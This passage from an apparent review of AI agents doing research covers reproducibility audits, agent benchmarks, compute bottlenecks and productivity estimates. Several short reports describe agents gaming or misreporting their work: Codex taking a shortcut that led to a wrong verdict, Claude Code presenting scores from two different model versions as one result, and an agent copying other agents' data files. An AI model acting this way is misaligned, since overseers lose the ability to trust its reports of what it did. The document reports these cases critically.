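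Agents can do some of the auditing, but they raise many false alarms. Shen, Wu and colleagues built an AI auditor, ReAgent, and compared its findings with the manual results. Its reported accuracy implies that it found 23 of the 28 inconsistent projects but also wrongly flagged 16 of the 68 consistent ones. An earlier automated method found all 28, but it flagged 94 of the 96 projects, too many to be useful as a filter. Counting both the code comparison and the rerun, ReAgent was right about 71% of projects, and Codex, an ordinary coding agent, was right about 35%. In one case, Codex took a shortcut to save computing and wrongly concluded that a real improvement was unverifiable.

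*Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026) warns about the same danger and proposes involving the authors. It reports that the ICML 2026 Open Reproductions initiative, which used AI to check conference papers, led some authors to confirm problems and correct their papers. *From Prose to Properties* (2026) describes agents that ran authors' original code and found that a paper on MMD-FUSE, a statistical method, stated a setting its code did not use. Reading the paper alone would not reveal this mismatch, and a rerun that compared only final numbers could miss it.

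### One success in fifteen

In early 2026, agents rarely produced findings worth checking. In *ResearchGym*, Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) took five well-regarded conference papers from 2025 and removed the new method from each. They gave an agent based on GPT-5 the data, the scoring code and the older baseline methods from each paper, with 12 hours and $10 to find a better method.

The agent beat the best baseline in one of 15 runs and completed 26.5% of the sub-tasks on average. Its one success was in explaining the predictions of models that analyse data over time. On one measure, it scored 0.589, well above both the baseline (0.448) and the withheld published method (0.463), but on a second it scored 0.525, below the baseline's 0.573. The claim that it surpassed the published method therefore depends on averaging the two measures.

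Even when Garikaparthi and colleagues described the withheld method to the agent, it failed to beat the baselines, usually because it could not get the method working or ran out of time. A lack of ideas was therefore not the main problem. In a separate test, Claude Code kept waiting for a training run whose log had stopped updating about eight hours earlier. It noticed that the file had not changed but decided that the computer was probably slow to write its output.

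Checking also caught results that only looked like successes. On a task that matched pictures with captions, Claude Code reported 79.0% for finding the right caption and 79.26% for finding the right picture. Both numbers were real, but each came from a different version of the model, and each version scored 0.1% on the other half of the task. Rerunning both versions would have confirmed the numbers. In another test, the agent copied data files from earlier agents' folders instead of generating its own, and the researchers then isolated the workspaces.

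These models are now several generations old, and newer agents find improvements much more reliably when the goal is to improve a single number. *Auto-Research Arena* (Chen, Ge and colleagues, 2026) turned Karpathy's task into nine problems, such as finding the smallest model or the shortest training time that reaches a given validation score. With Claude Opus 5, all six agent systems improved on the starting program in all nine. One system cut the model from 50 million parameters to 13 million. This target is much easier than ResearchGym's, though, because the starting program is deliberately plain and already scores slightly better than required.

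Open-ended research remains harder. *Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (2026) gave agents background similar to what the researchers behind 152 papers chosen for talks at ICLR had. In 456 attempts, the agents often failed to reach the researchers' key decisions. But a different decision isn't necessarily worse, and the successful ResearchGym agent used a different method from the one in the original paper. The result shows that agents don't yet do research the way these researchers do, but it doesn't show that they do it badly.

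### Findings in new settings

Chen, Ge and colleagues also tested whether the programs their agents had found in ten-minute training runs would still be better than the original program in longer ones. They chose six and trained each from scratch for an hour alongside the original. After 30 minutes, each had reached a validation score using 28% to 43% less time, text or training steps than the original needed to reach the same score. After an hour, all six were behind the original, with scores between 0.9365 and 0.9765 bits per byte compared with its 0.9295.

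The learning rate explains much of this. In one program it fell to zero after about 24 minutes, so the model learned nothing more. In another it reached a very low minimum after about 27 minutes. These schedules suited only the conditions of the search, like the settings whose effect reversed when Safdar and Saadeldin moved to a larger model. Extending the schedules to cover the full hour might have preserved some of the lead.

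The ideas behind the programs did better than the programs themselves. Chen, Ge and colleagues collected discoveries from all the searches and gave them to an agent that could combine and adapt them in hour-long runs. It reached 0.9112 with a model the same size as the original program's, a gain over that program of about 26 times the seed noise that Gao and colleagues measured in five-minute runs. An agent given the same hour-long runs without the discoveries might also have improved on the original, so it is uncertain how much the discoveries contributed.

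Improvements to the agents' own software can also transfer to other models. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) describes a system that repeatedly revised its own code, testing each revision with a small model, Gemini 3 Flash. The final version also improved results with two stronger models. On ALE-Bench, a set of difficult programming problems, Gemini 3 Flash with the new software scored 1,858, while the much stronger Fable 5 with the old software scored 1,796. The gains were smaller on MLE-Bench, which consists of Kaggle contests, and Fable 5's gain there was within one standard error.

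The assistant model from *Athanor* is another partial success. Its skill at multi-step tasks extended to two kinds of task the agents had never seen. It tied with Alibaba's assistant on the held-out tests, but was 4.2 points behind when the multi-step tasks were excluded.

Karpathy's loop has also worked for other people. *Large Discovery Models* (2026) ran it on an H100 as a baseline for a new search method. In about 255 experiments, the score fell from 1.0069 to 0.9767, an improvement of 0.030. Karpathy's own overnight session gained 0.028 and SkyPilot's parallel session gained 0.029, so three groups got nearly the same improvement with different numbers of experiments. The new search method reached 0.9342, which shows that the ordinary loop had stopped well short of what was possible.

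The results from Gao and colleagues include an autoresearch curve that ends at 0.9773. Like Karpathy's published chart, it has 15 kept changes in 83 experiments, so it most likely shows the same session and probably isn't a further replication.

These repeats make it very unlikely that the original gain was a fluke or an error in one person's set-up. They provide less evidence about whether the gain transfers, because they used nearly the same starting code and the same kind of five-minute run.

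### When a computer can settle the question

In mathematics, a computer can check a result completely. A person or an agent writes the proof in a formal language, and a small program called a proof checker confirms that every step follows from the rules of logic. The check has no random error, so trying a thousand proofs doesn't make a false one more likely to pass. An agent can therefore keep searching without producing the false improvements that accumulate in a training loop.

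*Formally Verified Autoresearch for Analyzing the Expressivity of Multi-Head Attention* (2026) describes an agent that worked unattended to produce theorems about what multi-head attention in transformers can represent. Multi-head attention runs several attention mechanisms side by side. Because the proofs are formally verified, readers can know the theorems are correct without rerunning the agent or trusting its account of its work.

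The agent's working records were much less reliable than the proofs. The agent spent long periods monitoring searches that had stalled, and repeated an incorrect explanation before correcting it. It also proposed a new bound that had to be withdrawn because a stronger one already existed. A proof checker cannot catch that mistake, because the weaker bound can still be correct. If a task is already known to need at least ten attention heads, a proof that it needs at least five is correct but adds nothing. People still have to decide whether a theorem is new and whether its formal statement means what they intended.

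Exact tests of computer programs can also be wrong, because people have to write them. SciCode is a collection of scientific programming problems with numerical tests written by scientists. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) cites an expert review that found contradictory instructions in SciCode, reference answers that nobody could reproduce, and tests so strict that they rejected correct solutions. An agent can fail a faulty test with correct code, or pass it by reproducing the test's mistake.

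Some changes an agent makes overnight allow an exact check. If it rewrites a calculation to run faster, the new code should give the same output as the old, apart from small rounding differences, and a program can compare the two on thousands of inputs in seconds. A change to the batch size or learning rate can't be checked this way, because it is supposed to produce a different model.

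## Compute limits and experiments that take days

Testing whether a new batch size helps a large model eventually requires training that model. Training runs can take three months or more, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). An agent can propose the next change in seconds, but this doesn't shorten the run, because each training step starts from the parameters that the previous step produced. Extra GPUs can divide the work within a step only up to a point. If a laboratory spends a week choosing each three-month run, an agent that chooses instantly saves about 7% of the total time.

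Even runs shorter than a day can add up to days of wasted time. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* describes a company system that ran more than 60 iterations of 9 to 19 hours each and wasted 18% of them, or roughly four to nine days of running time. The agent did not weigh what it might learn from an experiment against the time and compute the experiment would take.

In *Athanor*, the agents spent 87% of their session time waiting for jobs, and instant reasoning would have shortened the sessions by less than 4%. The GPUs cost $10,800 and the agents' language model about $1,074, so a free model would have saved at most 9% of the total.

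### Small runs in place of large ones

Laboratories rely on proxy runs because they can't afford to test every idea at full size. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) distinguishes three kinds: shrinking the model, training the full-sized model on less data, and doing both, which is the most common choice for large language models. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of training tokens, so cutting both to a tenth cuts the compute to a hundredth. Even so, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) point out in *Small-Scale Experiments* that experiments now cost more than the final training run.

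The simplest way to use proxy runs is to pick the idea with the best score. A more careful way is to train each version at several sizes and extend the trend. The usual formula for the trend, called a scaling law, is

loss = E + A/p^α + B/d^β

where p is the number of parameters, d is the number of training tokens, and the researcher fits the other values to the results. E is the loss that would remain however large the model and its training data became. If the two grow together, the loss above E falls by a roughly constant fraction with each doubling.

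In the invented example below, each doubling multiplies the loss above E by 0.90 for an old design and by 0.87 for a new one.

| Parameters | Old design | New design |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.600 | 0.660 |
| 20 million | 0.540 | 0.574 |
| 40 million | 0.486 | 0.500 |
| 10 billion (extrapolated) | 0.209 | 0.164 |

The old design wins all three small comparisons, so an agent using the keep-or-discard rule would reject the new one. The trend shows that the two would perform equally well at about 70 million parameters and that the new design would perform better above that size.

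Extrapolation can also go wrong if one run is badly tuned. Suppose a poor learning rate gave the new design 0.530 instead of 0.500 at 40 million parameters. A line through its smallest and largest runs would then predict 0.220 at 10 billion, and the old design would seem better.

Lourie and colleagues found that poor tuning is the main reason experiments on small models give misleading predictions about larger ones. They fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested the predictions on a model with 268 million. When they tried only four combinations of hyperparameters at each size, they could see no trend. With 64 the trend was clear but imprecise, and they needed 256 to estimate it accurately. Small models are harder to tune because fewer combinations work well. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of randomly chosen combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the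 best result, compared with 28.1% at 134 million.

The smallest models trained in under an hour on one GPU, so 16 GPUs could try 256 settings in at most 16 hours, which is encouraging for overnight agents. But an agent that tests each idea once, with settings tuned for the current best method, may be measuring how well the idea suits those settings rather than how good the idea is.

Lourie and colleagues tried their method on whether a transformer's normalisation layers should come before or after its other layers, a question that had taken researchers years to settle. Normalisation layers keep the values inside the network in a stable range. They found that putting them first works better as models grow. They trust this kind of qualitative conclusion more than exact predictions of the loss, because small errors grow when the trend is extended.

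The ranking of optimisers depends on batch size and training length as well as model size. *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size* (2026) compares five optimisers and finds that SOAP does best with smaller batches and Shampoo with the largest. *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) describes a study of models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters in which the advantage of matrix-based optimisers, such as Muon, shrank as models grew. The ranking also changed with the length of training, so a short proxy run can mislead even if the small model represents the large one well. Fitting a separate curve to each optimiser doesn't solve the problem, because *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers* (2026) shows that the fitted values can vary a great deal from one sample of runs to another.

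Small runs can also hide an idea's value. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, by the research group Epoch AI, compares the transformer with an older design, the LSTM. In runs of 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations, the LSTM would have needed 6.3 times as much compute to match the transformer. In runs of 3 × 10¹⁶ operations, it would have needed 26 times as much. If the same trend held for smaller runs, the transformer's advantage would disappear at around 10¹³ operations, and a researcher who tested nothing larger would have seen no reason to switch.

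### Whether more agents can make up for fixed compute

If well-chosen small runs could replace large ones, a laboratory could make faster progress by adding agents without buying more GPUs. If only large runs settle anything, the extra agents would soon be waiting for somewhere to test their ideas. Economists describe the two possibilities with one formula:

Y = [aK^r + (1 − a)L^r]^(1/r)

Y is the pace of research, K is the compute for experiments, L is research labour by people or agents, and a is the weight given to compute. The exponent r determines the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − r), which measures how easily one input can replace the other. Enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute when σ is above 1, but when σ is below 1, extra labour raises the pace of research only up to a limit.

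Suppose compute stays at 1, a is one half, and agents increase the supply of labour a hundredfold. With easy substitution (r = 0.5, σ = 2), the pace becomes

(0.5 + 0.5 × 100^0.5)² = 5.5² = 30

times what it was. With poor substitution (r = −0.4, σ = 0.71), it becomes

(0.5 + 0.5 × 100^−0.4)^−2.5 = 0.579^−2.5 = 3.9

times what it was.

| Increase in labour | Pace with easy substitution | Pace with poor substitution |
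|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 4.3 | 2.4 |
| 100 times | 30 | 3.9 |
| 1,000 times | 266 | 4.9 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 5.7 |

Y has a ceiling of 5.7 because, when r is negative, L^r approaches zero as L grows. That leaves only the compute term, so Y approaches a^(1/r), or 0.5^−2.5.

The −0.4 comes from a study of American factories. Epoch AI borrowed the figure for the debate over whether AI systems that improve their own algorithms could speed up progress enormously without more hardware. It knew of no good estimate for AI research, according to *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI.

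### Two estimates from the same companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ for AI research itself. They collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their method relies on how companies respond to prices:

ln(compute per employee) = constant + σ × ln(wage / price of compute)

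Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages. If σ is 1, a company buys ten times as much compute per employee and splits its spending between compute and wages as before. If σ is higher, it buys more than ten times as much and spends a larger share of its budget on compute.

Whitfill and Wu estimated an elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute of 2.58, which implies very easy substitution. When they instead measured compute by the number of experiments a company could run at the scale of its largest models, they got −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without more large experiments.

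The two versions disagree because they measure the price of compute differently. The first uses the price of a unit of compute, which fell sharply relative to wages. Companies spent a growing share of their money on compute as it got cheaper, as they would if it could easily replace labour. The second uses the price of an experiment at the scale of the largest models, which rose faster than wages because those models grew so quickly. By this measure, companies spent a growing share on something that was getting more expensive, which suggests that they couldn't replace it with labour.

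Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This makes the number of frontier-scale experiments the same for every company and year, which may push the second estimate towards zero. They acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong. The first estimate fell to 0.89, below the threshold of 1, when they changed how they calculated compute prices to allow for better algorithms making each chip more useful. Their data also end in 2024, when people still did almost all the research, so the estimates are weak evidence about agents that are faster or better than people.

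### The case for better-chosen experiments

Forethought argues that r is probably between −0.2 and 0 in AI research. At −0.2, the ceiling on the speedup is 32 instead of 5.7, and a thousandfold increase in labour makes research about ten times as fast. Forethought points out that studies of other industries typically cover a twofold change in the ratio of labour to capital, and that they count extra workers but not smarter or faster ones. AI researchers, unlike factory managers, can also run smaller experiments, design them better and stop the unpromising ones early.

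Some evidence suggests that agents can save compute by running short pilot experiments and stopping weak runs early. In *AI Research Preference Models* (2026), an agent used pilots to predict which of two ideas would do better. It was right 78.5% of the time with five minutes, 82.8% with 30 minutes and 84.0% with four hours. Guessing would be right half the time, so five minutes gave more than four-fifths of the improvement over guessing that four hours did. In *Experimental Experience Modeling for Autonomous Research* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an agent first consulted the results of past experiments and ran a small pilot only when those left it uncertain. Its research results improved. *AutoResearch-RL* (2026) reports up to 2.4 times as much progress for the same number of experiments when its agent abandoned weak runs early.

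These savings are useful and resemble those from screening ideas in stages. But a factor of 2.4 is small compared with the thousandfold increases in labour under debate, and an agent that already stops every hopeless run can't save more that way. The studies also don't show that a five-minute pilot can predict the result of a three-month run.

Forethought also argues that progress in algorithms doesn't require experiments near the scale of the largest models. Over the past decade, training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the world could run fewer of these experiments. If they were essential, progress should have slowed, but it didn't.

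Epoch AI's account of the transformer suggests that much of the measured progress may have come from a few old ideas whose advantage grew as companies trained larger models. If so, progress could continue with fewer large experiments as long as training compute kept rising, but it might slow if compute stopped growing. Epoch AI also quotes Alex Paino, who worked on training GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." It finds the case for a compute bottleneck suggestive but the data shaky.

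The formula may also be too simple. *Modeling a constant-compute automated AI R&D process* objects that the formula covers only a single period. If this year's ideas double what a chip can do, next year's researchers have in effect twice the compute, even if nobody buys new chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) separates the compute for experiments, for running agents and for training the final model, any of which could run short. Agents and experiments may also compete for the same chips, so running more agents may leave fewer chips to test their ideas.

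Chan and colleagues, who include people from OpenAI and Anthropic, call the evidence on compute limits mixed. They think the extent of the limit depends on whether experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest models, and they want AI companies to report how they divide their research budgets. Ho and Whitfill argue that new experiments would help more than further debate over the existing data. Epoch AI suggests testing what happens to progress when researchers are short of compute. In the ResearchArena project, faster GPUs did not improve the agents' papers, so compute is not the limit for every agent, and its effect may differ between weak and strong agents.

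### Proxies for physical tests

More computing power can't speed up an experiment that has to wait for a physical process, such as a crop growing. Physical experiments also use up materials, and researchers often can't undo them. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) contrasts mathematics, where a computer can check a candidate solution at almost no cost, with biology, where each test is slow, costly and only partly informative. Generating thousands of candidates therefore works well in mathematics, but in biology it creates a long queue of tests.

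Physical laboratories also use proxy runs. *Compressing the Validation Bottleneck* (2026) gives the example of a quick hardness test that can stand in for a slower test of how much pull a metal withstands before it breaks. This works within one family of alloys as long as hardness and strength rise together. It fails when hidden pores cause the metal to break, because pressing on the surface doesn't reveal them. The paper proposes an agent that predicts the slower test's result from quick measurements and orders the slower test only when the prediction is uncertain.

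### A year in a simulated greenhouse

*SlowLab* (Ding and Feng, 2026) tested how agents plan experiments that take half a year each. Each agent ran a simulated four-compartment greenhouse for one year. For each crop, it chose six settings, including day and night temperatures, carbon dioxide level and hours of artificial light, and couldn't change them after planting. A crop took 180 days, so each compartment had time for two. The agent could stop a crop early but would lose it.

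The agents didn't know the characteristics of the plant variety or the building, which differed between sites. At the end of the year, each agent recommended one group of settings, and Ding and Feng scored those settings by their average profit per square metre over three years of weather the agent had not seen. They compared three inexpensive language models with a Bayesian optimisation program on 48 new sites.

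| Method | Score before any experiments (€/m²) | Score after one year (€/m²) |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian optimisation | 29.34 | 33.62 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 28.35 | 29.62 |
| MiMo V2.6 Flash | 26.86 | 28.90 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 25.36 | 28.02 |

A standard grower's setting, which the Bayesian program started from, also scores 29.34. After a year of experiments, the three models had done little more than reach or approach a result that a grower could get without experimenting. Only DeepSeek's improvement was statistically significant. A separate search on eight of the sites found much better settings, which beat the grower's by 7.56 euros on average.

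The comparison favours the Bayesian program, which knew the grower's setting when the language models didn't and also used a statistical model fitted to earlier simulated crops. When Ding and Feng tried ordinary Bayesian optimisation without this knowledge in a pilot study, it finished 7.30 euros below the grower's setting. The result is therefore weak evidence for Bayesian optimisation in general, though it better supports the value of knowing where to start. A better start doesn't explain the whole gap, because the program also gained more during the year, 4.28 euros compared with between 1.27 and 2.65 for the language models.

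The language models planted the greenhouse in two waves. In at least 94% of the campaigns in which they could read measurements from growing crops, they planted nothing new until the first crops had finished, so they had only one chance to use what they had learned. They could have kept some compartments empty and planted them mid-season, after seeing how the first crops were doing, as the Bayesian program did.

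It is not clear that this would have helped. Neither the program nor the models did better with mid-season measurements than without them. Ding and Feng also gave the final records from some campaigns to other methods, which did not make significantly better recommendations. They conclude that the models' weakness probably lies in where they start and which settings they try.

The size of the gap depends on the simulation, which Ding and Feng have not calibrated to a real greenhouse. When they increased the heat exchanged through the side walls on 16 sites, the gap shrank for all three models, and MiMo finished slightly ahead. They also didn't test any of the strongest models. Each campaign cost five to eight cents in model fees, so in a real greenhouse, where one crop occupies a compartment for half a year, there would be little reason to choose a cheaper model.

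### When the instrument drifts

Other physical experiments take only minutes. *Principles and Techniques for Agentic Research in Experimental Physics* (2026) describes an agent that used defects in a diamond to detect faint magnetic signals from a sample. It ran 151 experiments in 20.8 unattended hours, or about one every eight minutes. Equipment drift shifted the measured frequency by tens of hertz during the session and limited the precision of 25 of the 34 experiments that the agent scored. Repeating a measurement averages out random noise, but drift can shift a whole series of measurements in the same direction, so a more stable instrument would have helped more than a faster agent.

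Agents can also misread what an instrument is doing. *Agentic AI for Scientific Reasoning in Autonomous Quantum Sensing Experiments* (2026) covers three diamond experiments lasting 6.3, 18.9 and 22.2 hours. After the longest, the agent needed a person's advice about a possible calibration error.

A team of agents at the Institute of Science Tokyo caught such a problem itself. In *Collaborative AI agents for autonomous experimental research with solid-state quantum spins*, Mansouri, Kimura and colleagues (2026) gave agents different roles, including a principal investigator that judged the others' work and an experimentalist that ran the instrument. People built the apparatus and set its safety limits, and the agents chose the research question. The principal investigator rejected 75 proposals over about 30 hours before it accepted one.

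The question concerned the spins of defects in diamond. Spin is a magnetic property that microwave pulses can change and a laser can read. Each defect responds slightly differently to a pulse. The agents proved that if each defect's response stays the same throughout a sequence, the minimum number of calibration measurements needed to predict the average response to any sequence of up to L pulses is L² + 1. For up to three pulses, the minimum is ten.

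To test this, the agents planned to use ten calibrations to predict the results of four other pulse sequences. The principal investigator rejected the first design because ordinary interpolation would have made the same predictions, so success would have proved nothing. It also set the accuracy limits and control measurements before the experiment began.

The first main run met all ten accuracy criteria but failed two controls. One checked that shifting the phase of every pulse by the same amount did not change the result. The experimentalist found that the signal had risen 7.6% during the morning and jumped another 2.9% at 11:48, when somebody switched on the room lights. The run alternated between two programs every ten minutes, so the programs had sampled the drifting signal at different times.

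The principal investigator classed the run as inconclusive. The agents first tried switching between the programs every 30 seconds, which still failed the controls, and then combined the programs into one, which passed. They repeated the six-hour measurement without relaxing the criteria, and this time it passed every test. The main quantity was 40.0 ± 0.4 thousandths of a photon count per shot. The prediction was 39.7 ± 1.3, whereas the interpolation methods had predicted zero.

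A loop that checked only accuracy would have accepted the first run. The principal investigator was cautious because the protocol already classed any run that failed a control as inconclusive. The episode is therefore less impressive as an example of judgment, but easier for other laboratories to copy. It is also a single success, reported by the people who built the system.

### Robots that work all night

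*Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* (Sisson, 2026) describes a visit to the A-Lab in Berkeley, California, where robots mix powders, bake them in furnaces and examine the products with X-rays. An AI agent interprets the results and proposes the next experiments. Sisson reports that the lab works roughly 100 times as fast as a human researcher, but doesn't explain how this was measured.

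An overnight training loop can reset a file after a crash, but the robots can't always recover from a jammed rack, a spilled sample or an empty ingredient container. When one of these stops the work at night, a graduate student gets an alert, checks the laboratory's cameras and tries to fix the problem remotely, though somebody has to be there to clean up spilled powder. In the early days, the team also had to attach an artificial finger to one machine so that the robots could start it.

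The A-Lab also shows that an automated laboratory can produce results faster than they are validated. In 2023 its team reported in *Nature* that the laboratory had made dozens of new materials by itself within days. Outside researchers questioned whether the materials were really new and whether the data supported the claims, and *Nature* later published a correction. Making more samples could not have answered either question, because somebody had to compare the materials with known ones and re-examine the measurements.

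## Human judgment and the speed of whole laboratories

When agents take over coding and running experiments at an AI company, people still have to choose the question, read the results and decide which ideas deserve a large training run. These steps used to take a modest share of a project's time, but they take most of it once everything else is fast.

Amdahl's law, which the computer architect Gene Amdahl proposed in 1967 for machines with several processors, gives the size of the effect:

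speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time taken by work that becomes faster, and s is how many times faster that work becomes. Suppose a project takes ten weeks, with six for writing code and running experiments and four for judgment. If agents do the six weeks' work ten times faster, it takes 0.6 weeks, and the whole project takes 4.6. The speed-up is 1 / (0.4 + 0.06), or about 2.2. Judgment's share of the total time rises from 40% to 87%.

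| Share of the work that becomes faster | 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |

When agents handle 60% of the work, making them another ten times faster adds little to the project's overall speed-up. Halving the four weeks of human judgment would raise it from 2.2 to 3.8 times.

Running several projects at once doesn't remove the limit. A researcher can read one project's results while agents work on the next, but each project still needs four weeks of human attention, so one researcher can finish at most 2.5 times as many projects as before. The law also assumes that the human work takes the same amount of time. If agents run ten times as many experiments and the results take two extra weeks to read, the project takes 6.6 weeks and the speed-up drops to 1.5.

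### Where the work piles up

A backlog builds when agents produce results faster than a researcher can check them. A researcher who can check five results a day has no backlog when four arrive, but if agents raise the supply to 40 a day, the backlog grows by 35 each day.

Codreanu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain for *AI in Science*, a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. Nearly half used AI every day, and on average they said it saved them nearly seven hours a week. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as AI makes some stages of research easier, the bottleneck moves to later ones, such as testing and checking.

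The survey's findings fit Amdahl's law, but they rely on what scientists remember and believe. The survey also covers AI tools in general, and few of these scientists are likely to have had agents running experiments overnight. A longer list of hypotheses isn't necessarily bad if the scientist can pick better ones from it.

Checking can also continue after publication. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released a collection of mathematical results from an internal model. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because a sign error had undermined an argument and the work that depended on it. It revised fourteen others the same day and made more corrections later in the month. Many of the proofs came with formal versions, so checking was unusually easy in this field.

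### From lines of code to research speed

Companies that want to know how much faster their researchers have become can easily count code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers each contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in the years up to 2024, but calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain".

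Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to work out what the eightfold increase implies about research. The simplest version of the argument uses the Cobb–Douglas function, a standard economic formula for output that needs two inputs:

Y = C^β × N^(1−β)

Y is research output, C is the amount of code, N is everything else a researcher produces, such as ideas and experimental designs, and β is the share of time researchers spent coding before they had agents. If C rises by a factor of M and N stays the same, Y rises by a factor of M^β. Kwa sets β at one half, so an eightfold increase in code multiplies research output by the square root of 8, or about 2.83.

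Code and other work may be easier or harder to substitute for each other than this formula assumes. Kwa therefore repeated the calculation with the more general formula that economists also use for compute and labour, varying the elasticity of substitution, σ. The last column below gives researcher uplift, Kwa's term for the factor by which a researcher's total output rises.

| σ | Coding speed-up needed for eight times the code | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
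|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 (Cobb–Douglas) | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

In the top row, coding is 23 times as fast, and researchers spend most of the time they save on other work. In the bottom row, it is only about four times as fast, but they spend nearly the whole day coding. In both rows, researchers produce eight times as much code, and the uplift is nearly the same. The similarity in uplift is partly a coincidence, because the result is least sensitive to σ when the amount of code increases by a factor of about e², or 7.4, which is close to 8.

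Amdahl's law corresponds to a σ of zero, where research needs code and other work in fixed proportions. In that case, if coding took half of researchers' time and then became instant, they would do twice as much research and write twice as much code. An eightfold increase in code therefore implies either that extra code can partly replace other work or that much of the new code contributes little to research.

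Kwa sets β, the share of their time that researchers used to spend coding, at one half throughout, but admits substantial uncertainty about it. The estimated uplift depends far more on β than on σ. Under Cobb–Douglas, uplift is 1.9 when β is 0.3 and 4.3 when β is 0.7, so the conclusion that it exceeds 2 fails if β is less than a third.

The argument also assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. In a METR trial in early 2025, ten open-source developers wrote somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. Dividing by 1.83, roughly the middle of that range, cuts the eightfold increase to 4.4-fold. In the version of Kwa's model where agents speed up minor code more than important code, the smaller increase lowers the uplift from 2.33–2.66 to 1.84–2.08.

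Agents also lead people to write programs they would never have written by hand. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool that draws a diagram of all the tasks in a project. Researchers may also spend more time coding simply because it has become more fun, which would break the assumption that they divide their time to get the most research done.

However, Kwa assumes that AI helps only with code, which probably makes the estimate too low. Kwa settles on about 2.5, though others at METR disagree with the argument. It seems best to treat 2.5 as one plausible value in a range from somewhat below 2 to above 4.

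Even a correct estimate of how much AI speeds up researchers would overstate how much it speeds up the laboratory, because research also needs compute. Kwa cites a rough formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, in which the pace of research is labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If researchers become 2.83 times as productive and compute stays the same, research goes 1.77 times as fast.

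Asking researchers directly is simpler but less reliable. In a survey of Anthropic's staff in March 2026, the median respondent claimed a fourfold increase in output. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asks what question the staff were given and how long they spent answering it. METR (2026) raised similar objections to a survey of model use in its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, including objections to the sample size and the way Anthropic framed the survey. METR has good reason to distrust such answers, because developers in its 2025 trial believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Those developers had less experience with AI than Anthropic's staff, so the error at Anthropic may be smaller.

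### What OpenAI measures

OpenAI has published two sets of internal figures. In September 2026, it announced in *Research acceleration* that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

In mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. As eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains, this means 24.8 hours of agent running time for every eight hours of human work, including the time of agents that other agents start. The ratio measures running time, not research output, so an agent that fails for eight hours still adds a full workday to the total.

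The number of experiments per active experimenter was also at its highest in August since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. OpenAI notes that its compute had grown significantly too, so the extra experiments could come from agents, extra machines or both.

In OpenAI's figures for a six-month period, researchers intervened at least once in more than half of the successful agent tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by stage of research, measured in tokens. Deciding what to work on made up a minimal share, but this probably understates the agents' part in decisions, because making a decision takes far fewer tokens than writing a program.

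A disruption in August suggests that OpenAI had more ideas for experiments than GPUs to run them. New security rules restricted work with the Astra class of models, and in the following week the number of GPUs assigned to reinforcement learning on these models fell by 59%. Other reinforcement-learning work took up about 85% of the freed capacity within that same week, so researchers evidently had other experiments waiting. It is unclear whether those experiments were as valuable as the ones they replaced.

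OpenAI's second report, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), followed in November. It estimates that in October agents completed, without any help, 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13% to 35%, according to The Rundown AI. The mix of tasks also changed, so the increases may partly reflect researchers learning what to delegate, as well as better agents.

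The average combines very different results for different kinds of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, contrasts the 79% success rate for monitoring training runs with the 75% failure rate for complex inference code, the software that runs a finished model for its users.

Whether such success rates save any human time depends on how long it takes to brief the agent and check its work. Suppose a task takes a person T hours, briefing and checking take c hours, and the agent succeeds with probability q. If the person has to do the whole task after a failure, delegating saves on average

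qT − c

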